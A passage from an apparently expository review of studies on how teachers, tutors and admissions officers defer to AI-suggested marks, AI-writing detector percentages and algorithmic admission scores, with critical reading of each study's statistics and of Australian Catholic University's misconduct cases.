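A teacher who leaves the harsh 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who raises it to the full 8 has a gap of 0. The average gap doesn't show how many teachers left the mark unchanged. An average of 1.5 could mean that half kept the 5 and half raised it to 8, or that everyone gave 6.5.

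| | Mean gap, colleague label | Mean gap, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

### Harsh marks: 14% or 22%

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.386 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought an algorithm had given it ended up 1.586 points away. Leaving the mark unchanged would have put them 3 points away, so these distances are 46% and 53% of the original error.

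Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger. This figure comes from a regression that estimates the label's effect at about 0.30 points (0.30 / 1.386 ≈ 22%). The raw means give a smaller increase of about 14% (0.200 / 1.386).

The regression compares teachers within the same county and subject, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education, experience and how leniently they marked a practice exercise. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but with 677 teachers, one group can easily have more teachers by chance from counties where marks are corrected thoroughly. If more of these teachers saw the AI label, the raw difference would understate the label's effect. Comparing teachers within counties and subjects raises the estimate from 0.200 to 0.264, and also adjusting for personal characteristics raises it to 0.300.

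In a randomised experiment, adjustment usually makes an estimate more precise without changing it much, so it is slightly concerning that adjustment increased this one by half. But the adjusted estimate's interval includes the raw difference, so the two figures don't really conflict. By either estimate, the label makes a difference of two or three tenths of a mark out of ten. This is small compared with the error that remained under both labels, even though the screen showed that four of the five elements were right.

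### Lenient marks

For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, says teachers corrected these mistakes at similar rates whatever the source. That describes the averages fairly, but the interval is wide, running from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger. The study could therefore have missed an effect as big as the one for harsh marks.

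The evidence that teachers defer to an AI only when it is strict depends on the method of analysis, and it is weaker than the evidence that the label mattered for harsh marks. The adjusted estimates for harsh and lenient marks differ by 0.41 points. If the two estimates are independent, their intervals imply a standard error of about 0.28 for that difference, so chance could explain it. Goulas and colleagues do find a significant difference when they analyse both versions in one model.

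The gaps for lenient marks, 1.93 and 1.81 points, were larger than those for harsh marks, so the null result does not mean that teachers were good at correcting lenient marks. Some teachers may have been unwilling to lower a student's mark from 5 to 2, whoever had awarded the 5. The researchers reversed the direction of the error by changing the student's work, so lenient marks always went to a weak student and harsh marks to a strong one. Sympathy for a struggling student could therefore enlarge the lenient gap even if teachers did not trust the displayed mark.

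### Which teachers deferred more

The label effect for harsh marks was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not statistically distinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

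A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise caution. The division by technological literacy is also odd. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the "low" group must have thought themselves quite capable.

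The subgroup figures measure how much more error teachers left under the AI label than under the colleague label, not how much they left under the AI label overall. Monash Business School overlooks this distinction in its publicity for the study, which describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. If younger teachers left an error of 1.0 under the colleague label and 1.4 under the AI label, while older teachers left 1.6 under both, the younger teachers would show the larger label effect but still correct the AI's mistakes better.

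### Perceived ability and responsibility

After entering their mark, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For each perception they estimate

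indirect effect = (effect of the label on the perception) × (relation of the perception to the gap)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The indirect effect through perceived responsibility was 0.143 points, or 48%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap heavily, so they are not separate portions of the effect. The researchers' explanation is that teachers left the strict algorithm's mark in place because they saw the algorithm as competent and accountable.

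This explanation is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. In both versions, teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's, though the difference was smaller for harsh marks. An indirect effect is the product of two effects, so it is positive only if both have the same sign. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, then higher perceived ability must have gone with a smaller gap, the opposite of the proposed explanation. The paper states both that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version and that the label lowered it. Until this contradiction is resolved, we can learn very little from the 73% figure.

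The timing of the questions also makes the results harder to interpret. The team sensibly asked for the mark first, so that questions about fairness and competence would not influence it. But a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged may call its source competent to justify that decision, in which case the mark affects the perception. A third factor could also affect both the mark and the perception. For example, a teacher who skimmed the checklist would miss the error and have no reason to doubt the grader. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the mediation results suggestive. A stronger test would randomly vary what teachers know about the grader, such as its past accuracy, and measure whether their corrections change.

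Teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague and leaned against letting AI grade (an average of −1.03 on the scale from −5 to 5), yet they left more of its harsh error in place. This gap between attitude and behaviour doesn't depend on the mediation analysis. As Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant". Low trust also accompanies compliance in hiring. Surveys of assessors' opinions of a system may therefore be poor predictors of whether they will correct it.

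Megalokonomou thinks people read strictness as competence. That might explain why teachers give a harsh AI more credit than a lenient one, but not why they defer to it more than to an equally harsh colleague. Teachers may also have recognised the colleague's 5 as a slip but suspected that the algorithm had weighted the five elements in a way they couldn't see, though the experiment did not test this.

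### What the experiment isolates

Every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment measures the effect of the label but not of the number itself. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, but no teacher marked the same work without one. Perhaps many Greek teachers would give 7 to a student with four elements out of five because they think the missing one is important. Some of the 1.386-point gap would then reflect their own standards. The label effect remained when the researchers raised or lowered the fair mark by a point, but that doesn't show what mark teachers would have given without a suggestion.

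Each teacher judged only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to distrust a grader that keeps making mistakes. No student received the marks, and the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers with a real class might check more carefully, or less carefully after marking dozens of scripts. The checklist made the error unusually easy to find, and most marking has no comparable checklist.

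Other experiments on labels have mostly found little difference between algorithms and people. The Dutch civil servants described earlier followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions and revise their answers after advice from a GPT model. Neither the adviser's label ("AI chatbot" or human "expert") nor the correctness of the advice significantly affected how much weight the students gave it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human ones.

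In an experiment by Kaufmann (2019), by contrast, teachers choosing which student should get extra mathematics tutoring were especially likely to follow human counsellors' advice. The Greek result is best read as a small effect found under particular conditions, and it doesn't establish that teachers generally obey machines.

### Tutors who rejected correct advice

The Greek experiment could detect over-reliance on the displayed mark but not under-reliance, because that mark was always wrong. Moving towards the displayed mark looks bad in this experiment, but it can make a teacher more accurate when the software is usually right. For example, a teacher's own marks might be off by 1 point on average, and the teacher might always move halfway towards the displayed mark. If the software is exactly right on four scripts out of five and 3 points off on the fifth, the teacher's average error falls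 to 0.5 on the four and rises to at most 2 on the fifth. The average error over all five scripts is then at most 0.8, down from 1.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors' replies to students were effective praise, which should be specific and credit effort rather than talent. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already agreed on the right answers. Each participant judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with each of four displays of GPT-4's advice. One showed only GPT-4's verdict, and the others added a written explanation, highlighted passages or both. The researchers chose the replies so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

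| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Online group, no AI | Online group, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Right answers overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Chen and colleagues count a wrong answer as over-reliance whenever the AI also misjudged the reply, which gives a rate of 66% for the tutors. But these replies were hard, and tutors got 52% of them wrong without AI. The AI's wrong verdicts added only about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the online group's.

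Correct AI verdicts reduced errors by about 5 percentage points among tutors and 9 in the online group. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, its correct verdicts raised the online group's overall accuracy by about 7 points, while its errors lowered it by a little over 4. Tutors gained and lost about 3 to 4 points, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Neither group matched the 80% accuracy of the AI alone.

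The tutors gave the wrong answer on about a fifth of the replies where the AI was right, and Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often override correct advice. Expertise is a doubtful explanation, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better without AI than people recruited online. They seem to have had professional confidence without the better judgement to justify it. The study also doesn't establish that tutors gained less from AI than the online recruits, since the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant.

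Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. Tutors took about 6 seconds per reply with the verdict alone and about 10 with a written explanation.

In a related study, *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. Their accuracy fell to 29.4% on the questions where they disagreed with the AI, and the paper interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. But people who disagree with a usually accurate AI will mostly be wrong, even if they do so rarely and for sensible reasons.

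### Marking with an AI suggestion or without one

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered an experiment with about 1,500 teachers. A third would see no AI mark, a third would see one, and a third would see the same mark with a short rationale. The AI mark would be right on some exercises and wrong on others, so the experiment could distinguish between teachers deferring to the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

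Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, which assigns 3,000 teachers to mark a real student's script with no AI, an untrained chatbot, or an assistant built to be either "fair" or "harsh". It also varies the student's name to test whether AI support reduces or increases bias. Neither registration reports findings.

A field experiment in Ghana, with real jobs at stake, already has results. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a non-profit that hires graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, each marked from 1 to 5, and those with at least 18 points in total go on to a day of interviews and exercises. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to marking by humans alone, by GPT-4 alone, or by humans with GPT-4's help. In the assisted group, markers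 gave their own mark, then saw GPT-4's and entered a final one. The assessors at the interview stage did not know which method had selected a candidate.

Selection by GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants hired by about 11 percentage points, which was 73% more than with human marking. Giving human markers help from the same model did not significantly improve hiring, and marking took slightly longer. Markers' first marks agreed with GPT-4's about a third of the time, and in most cases their final marks still differed from GPT-4's.

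Some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from its higher average marks rather than better judgement. With a fixed threshold of 18, higher marks send more people to interview, so more can earn an offer even if the marker is no better at telling strong applicants from weak ones. That would still have been useful to this organisation, which leaves places empty when it finds too few good candidates. The gain could be much smaller for an employer with a fixed number of interview slots.

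About 60% of applicants had used a language model for at least one essay, and markers were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's suggestion on those essays, although the marking criteria did not mention AI use. As the markers read more applications, they seem to have learned to recognise AI-written text and to distrust GPT-4's suggestions, which didn't penalise it. Unlike the Greek teachers, they had formed their own view before seeing the suggestion and had many chances to notice that the software's standards differed from theirs.

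AI suggestions can also make marking more useful to students. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on essays either alone or with AI suggestions that they could keep, edit or discard. Students revised their essays better after the AI-assisted feedback. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) compares the improvement to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile, or about half a standard deviation.

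The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements against the marking criteria and corrected the other 12%. The university presents this as evidence that human oversight matters, but the agreement rate alone can't show that. The assistants caught every error if the AI was wrong only on the 12% they changed, but they missed at least half of its errors if it was wrong on 25%.

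## AI-writing detector percentages and misconduct cases at universities

In addition to suggested marks, many lecturers have since 2023 seen a percentage estimating how much of a student's work was written by AI. In April of that year, Turnitin, whose plagiarism-detection software is common in universities, added an AI-writing detector to its reports. A report may show "84%" at the top and highlight most of the essay in blue.

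### What the percentage counts

Turnitin's percentage is the share of sentences that its software counts as AI-written, not the probability that the student cheated. According to Turnitin's answers to instructors' questions, its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and sentences above a threshold count as AI-written. If 42 of 50 sentences exceed the threshold, the lecturer sees 84%, whether their scores were close to 1 or barely above the threshold. The software ignores lists, tables and references, so the figure may not describe the whole document.

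The percentage also does not show whether the student broke a rule. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a high score can reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

An 84 from one detector is not comparable with an 84 from another, because detectors report different things. GPTZero estimates the probability that a whole document is human, AI-written or mixed, and *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* warns against reading that probability as a share of the text. Pangram, another commercial detector, can return one of three verbal labels.

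Turnitin withholds its least reliable scores. In its tests, false positives, meaning human text flagged as AI-written, were more common when the score was below 20%. The company used to print these scores with an asterisk. Since July 2024, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, reports have shown "*%" instead of a number for scores from 1% to 19%, with no highlighting. Lecturers can no longer be swayed by a specific low score such as 12%, but they can still infer from the asterisk that the software found something, because a score of zero appears as 0%.

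### How many flags are wrong

Turnitin aims to keep its *false-positive rate*, the share of human-written documents that the detector flags, below 1% for whole documents. A lecturer with a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged documents are human-written, which depends on how many students used AI.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector catches 80 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 9 of its 89 flags, about one in ten, are wrong. At 4%, it flags 36 human essays, so 36 of its 116 flags, almost a third, are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends heavily on how many of the essays are AI-written.

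| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Wrong flags at a 1% rate | Wrong flags at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 of 26 (38%) | 39 of 55 (71%) |
| 100 | 9 of 89 (10%) | 36 of 116 (31%) |
| 500 | 5 of 405 (1%) | 20 of 420 (5%) |

Turnitin has published a 4% figure, but it applies to single sentences. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, described it as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written. That description confuses the two quantities listed separately in the table. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* gives lower rates, 0.2% for sentences and 0.7% for documents.

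A lecturer can apply the same reasoning to one student. In the example, the detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 80. If the lecturer has watched a student write well in class and puts the chance of AI use at 1 in 100, the flag raises the odds to 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%.

Now that AI use is common, false flags make up a smaller share of all flags, but permitted use matters more. If a detector flags 89 students, 80 of them correctly, and 30 of those 80 had permission to use AI, only 50 of the 89 flags point to misconduct. A more accurate detector would still flag the 30 students who had permission.

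Even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives when a university checks a large number of assessments. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* uses the example of an institution with 480,000 assessments a year, where a 1% rate yields 4,800 false positives. That figure assumes students wrote all the work themselves; if AI wrote half of it, there would be 2,400.

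### Error rates of current detectors

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 test described in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

Newer detectors do much better on text that people wrote unaided. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and the false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific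 Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. The applicants' essays are reasonably close to student writing, though published abstracts are less comparable to first-year essays.

Detectors now err mostly by missing AI-generated text. Pangram's miss rate for AI-rewritten abstracts ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and it depended strongly on which language model had done the rewriting. Turnitin accepts such misses to keep false accusations rare. Its list of models it can detect in English includes none released after March 2026, though it may still catch text from some newer ones.

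Detectors cause the most trouble with text that a person wrote and an AI edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on what AI use the university allows. Software that disguises AI text raised GPTZero's miss rate on the older set from 44% to 96%. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submits a generated essay and disguises it.

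The percentage is also a poor measure of how much AI a student used. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University submitted 81 sample essays to Turnitin. It flagged none of the wholly human ones. It often overstated the AI content of essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written and understated it for those above 70%. (The sample is too small to check the 1% claim. Even if all 81 had been human-written, zero false flags would be compatible with a rate of nearly 4%.)

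### How a high percentage changes marking

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested how an AI detector's display affects the person reading it. They gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper on online education, written to be of middling quality. Each teacher first saw a report from a fictitious detector, which put the AI content at either 7% or 87%. Half the teachers in each group also saw four formulaic sentences in the paper marked in red, with a prompt to review them.

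| Report | Mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1–7) | Readiness to intervene (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

Raising the percentage from 7% to 87% lowered the mark by about 13 points without highlighting and 20 with it. Highlighting sentences in red made no significant difference to the mark at 7% but lowered it by another 9 points at 87%. "Readiness to intervene" combines three stated intentions: to require a revision, to remind the student of the rules and to ask how the student wrote the paper.

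Some of the drop in ratings could be reasonable, because a teacher who believes software wrote a paper has grounds to give the student less credit for originality. But ratings of structure fell too, and the quality of an argument's structure doesn't depend on who wrote it. Teachers may not have judged structure separately, since their answers on all the quality scales were closely correlated.

The effect is so large that it should be treated with caution. Marks within each group had a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so the gap in marks between the two reports without highlighting is about two and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for an experiment of this kind. Du and colleagues also excluded 18 of 232 respondents, and their criteria for contradictory answers could remove a teacher who thought the paper was AI-written but still rated it highly, exactly the kind of teacher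 whose marking the report had not influenced. This rule inflates the gap, though 18 people are too few to explain one this large.

No group in the experiment marked the paper without a report, so part of the difference in marks may come from the 7% raising them rather than the 87% lowering them. Only 16 of the teachers had used a detector before, all the teachers read the same single paper, and no student's degree depended on the mark. The experiment is decent evidence that an extreme percentage can change a mark. It doesn't show how often a displayed percentage leads an instructor to report a student, and there seems to be no sound experiment that does.

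Weaker evidence on reporting is mixed. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes a teaching team that saw detection rates such as 29%, 35% and 43%, each with a warning to treat it cautiously, and concluded it was "evident" that a fifth of the class had used AI. The teaching assistants had already noticed abrupt changes of style, so the percentages were not the team's only reason. By contrast, *New Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, describes a test in which graders formally reported only 55% of AI-written papers, although they had detector flags and instructions to report any suspicion.

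Suspicion can also lower a mark when no detector is involved. In Isley's study, five admissions officers rated essays lower when they thought AI had written them. The effect remained after adjustment for the essays' measured quality and for whether AI had actually written them. Du and colleagues recommend that teachers mark the paper before opening the detector's report. In the experiments on risk scores, judging before seeing the score improved accuracy only slightly, but marking first would at least record what the teacher thought of the paper before suspecting the student.

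### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had access to Turnitin's detector from April 2023 until March 2025. Two weeks after the launch, ACU told staff in *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023) to treat the percentage as an initial flag and never as the sole evidence for an allegation. In a 2024 notice, *Turnitin enhanced similarity report*, ACU warned that it would dismiss any case lodged without other signs of AI use.

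A later investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), cited internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated", saying that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

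These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, at most 600 concerned anything else. Half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so there could have been at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed, which would leave more than half of the 6,000 with some other outcome or none. Either many cases closed with a lesser finding, or the internal figures are wrong, as the university maintains. The university gave no total of its own and would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused. The number of cases that began with a Turnitin percentage is also unknown, because the 6,000 referrals include all kinds of misconduct and lecturers could refer work without a detector report.

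Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the sole evidence, but Bergin reports that emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff opened cases based on the report and the university dismissed them only when someone reviewed the file.

A paramedic student said the case against them rested on a report that marked 84% of their essay as AI-written. When they asked for more evidence, they said, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Several students said they had little time to respond and had to prove their innocence. Madeleine, a nursing student, said she waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript. She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. The ABC itself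 saw e-mails in which integrity officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories. Broadley said the university had stopped this practice, and admitted that investigations had sometimes taken too long.

Bergin reports that ACU found the detector ineffective and had known of problems with it for more than a year before dropping it. ACU's own, milder announcement, *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), described a pilot in which staff would lose access to the percentages from 17 March 2025, after consultation and because of "several key concerns". Lecturers could still use other evidence to refer suspected AI use.

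The rule against relying on the percentage alone was sensible, but it protects students only if the other evidence is independent of the percentage. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists signs such as invented references, repetitive material and an absence of typing errors. An invented reference is strong evidence that something is wrong, but careful students also submit essays without typing errors. A lecturer who has just seen a score of 84% will probably find one or two of the weaker signs in almost any essay.

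### Drafts, version histories and interviews

The notes that ACU requested are a form of process evidence, which records how a student produced the work and, unlike a percentage, is raw information.

Students can easily provide drafts and plans as evidence if they have kept them. Canta's *Reliability of AI checking software called into question by students*, an article in a New Zealand student magazine, describes a student who received an automatic C- after a detector flagged her assignment as 100% AI-written. She said she used her planning records to show how she had done the work. Students who throw their notes away don't have this defence, so a university that wants to use drafts as evidence should ask for them when it sets the assignment.

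A version history, the log of changes that many word processors save, is more detailed. It can show whether an essay was written over two weeks or pasted in all at once. ACU's guidance treats very short editing times without drafts as a sign of AI use. However, students who write in one program and paste the text into another leave the same trace, and a student can avoid leaving it by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer. The log also exposes deleted sentences and the hours at which the student worked. A search history is far more intrusive, since it can reveal illness, religion or a job hunt.

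An interview tests whether a student understands the work they submitted. Lakehead University's *AI Detection Tools & Academic Integrity Investigations* advises instructors to check whether students can explain their research process and answer basic questions about the subject, and notes that the conversation sometimes clears them. But a student can study a generated essay well enough to discuss it, and nervous students may struggle to explain essays they wrote themselves. These error rates are much harder to measure than a detector's, because there is no collection of interviews with students known to be innocent comparable to Turnitin's 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT.

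Interviews also take a lot of staff time. If two members of staff spend half an hour on each of the 89 flagged essays in the earlier example, that takes 89 working hours. Interviewing all 1,000 students would take 1,000 hours. Using the detector to choose whom to interview saves most of that time, but nobody would then question the students who submitted the 20 AI-written essays it missed.

### A flag as the start of a conversation

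Turnitin defends its detector by saying it never meant the percentage to be conclusive. Josh Johnston, the company's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation". Chechitelli's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* advises instructors to plan for false positives, tell students about them in advance and assume good intent when the evidence is unclear. Arcadia University, which kept the detector after a pilot, likewise calls the percentage a starting point for review.

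The best argument for this position is that people judge badly without a detector. Isley's admissions officers judged a set of essays of which roughly half were AI-written, according to GPTZero. Their answers imply that they suspected about 72% of the AI-written essays and 34% of the human ones. In the class of 1,000 with 100 AI-written essays, readers like these would suspect 72 of the AI-written essays and about 310 human ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the officers had to lean one way or the other on every essay, and a lecturer often knows how a student usually writes. Still, if a university switches its detector off, its lecturers will go on suspecting students and will have worse evidence to base their suspicions on.

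The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gave cost, unreliability and bias as reasons for dropping the tool, and stated that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. Recent tests suggest that last claim is too strong, at least for essays written entirely by AI.

The defence is weaker on what happens after the flag. A student quoted by UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, said the only question at their hearing was whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week later. The Conversation's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* recommends shorter investigations and access to counsellors, which suggests that such proceedings are far from a chat with a tutor. If Du's result holds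 outside the laboratory, the student's mark may also have fallen before anyone speaks to them. A university that sends a formal allegation and withholds a transcript for six months is not following Turnitin's recommendation, which a lecturer could meet by asking the student after class how the essay came about.

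## Admissions officers shown one of two conflicting scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a displayed score changes real decisions, whereas the experiments with Greek teachers and AI-detector reports affected no real student's mark. The field experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in 2022, of which the admissions office accepted 5.4%.

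The university's older scoring tool relied on standardised test scores, so it was no longer much use after the university stopped requiring them during the pandemic. Applications were also rising. The researchers built a replacement that estimates each applicant's chance of admission from the same office's past decisions. It uses grades, courses, essays, activities, intended major and personal details such as race and family ties to the university, but not test scores or recommendation letters. Officers saw the result as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 is the tenth of applicants with the highest estimated chance. They could use it to decide which files to read first, or to look again at a file that might otherwise get little attention. No applicant was admitted or rejected automatically because of the score.

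### Two models instead of a false score

Researchers can measure a score's influence by showing some people a raised score and others a lowered one, as Vaccaro and Waldo did with COMPAS scores. Their participants' answers did not affect the defendants. In a real admissions round, researchers would be knowingly giving officers scores that were too low for some applicants, who might lose places as a result.

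Lee and colleagues avoided this by using *predictive multiplicity*, where models of similar accuracy can give conflicting predictions about the same person. In the COMPAS data analysed in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of defendants, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%. Models can also agree on every yes-or-no prediction but estimate different probabilities. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two such models put the same person's risk at 9.3% and 40%.

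The admissions researchers trained two models by the same method on the same kinds of facts. Model 1 learned from 2020–21 applications, and Model 2 learned from both 2019–20 and 2020–21 applications. The researchers compared the models using AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. On 2020–21 applications that neither model was trained on, Model 1 scored 86.9% and Model 2 scored 87.8%.

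Yet the two models put 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment in different deciles. Their scores differed by 1.49 deciles on average and correlated at 0.75. The conflicts were most common in the middle of the range. The university rejects almost everyone, so applicants in the middle deciles probably all have low and similar estimated chances, and a small difference between the models can move someone by a decile or two.

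For each application, the researchers drew at random which model's score the officers would see. The officers didn't know which model had produced it.

The ethical argument for this design is that no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. This slightly overstates the case, because Model 2 had done a little better in both of the team's checks, including one on early applications from the same admissions year (82.0% against 80.9%). Lee and colleagues argue that Model 2's older data might have made it less accurate in the main round. They also acknowledge that the experiment had real consequences for applicants whose file carried the lower score. But a university that simply picks one model exposes its applicants to the same luck without finding out whether it matters.

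### How the random draw measures sensitivity

Let Y(s) be 1 if officers would admit a given applicant when the screen shows score s, and 0 if they would not. If the models gave the applicant different scores, call the higher one H and the lower one L. Algorithmic sensitivity is then the average difference between the two outcomes:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)], over all applicants with two different scores

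Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same applicant, because officers decide once, with one score on the screen. The random draw makes it possible to compare groups instead. Among the applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, chance alone determined who appeared with the higher score and who with the lower. The two groups should therefore have equally strong files, and a difference in their admission rates, beyond sampling error, must come from the displayed score. The same reasoning applies to the applicants whom Model 2 scored higher. The overall estimate combines the two differences:

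AS = ω₁ × AS₁ + ω₂ × AS₂

AS₁ is the difference in admission rates among applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, and AS₂ is the difference among those whom Model 2 scored higher. The weights, 0.501 and 0.499, are the two groups' shares.

A simpler comparison, between all applicants shown with Model 1's score and all those shown with Model 2's, would have missed even a large effect. Each model gave the higher score about half the time, so the effects would have cancelled out.

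This measure doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a place. That suits admissions, where a university assembles a class with several aims in mind and no later outcome proves a decision right. It also means the experiment can't show whether officers would have made better decisions by following the score more closely.

### The estimate

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
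|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 scored higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All with different scores | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 (0.33) |

Applicants were an estimated 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score. If the score made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that which score officers saw affected their decisions.

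They also checked whether the choice of model mattered more for particular groups. On average, Model 2 scored first-generation students and applicants from underrepresented minorities about half a decile higher than Model 1. Showing the higher score had no significant effect in any group, though the estimate for minority applicants, 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, is too imprecise to rule one out.

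The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, which rules out a large effect in absolute terms. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. That would matter to an applicant, especially if it depended on which year's data a model was trained on.

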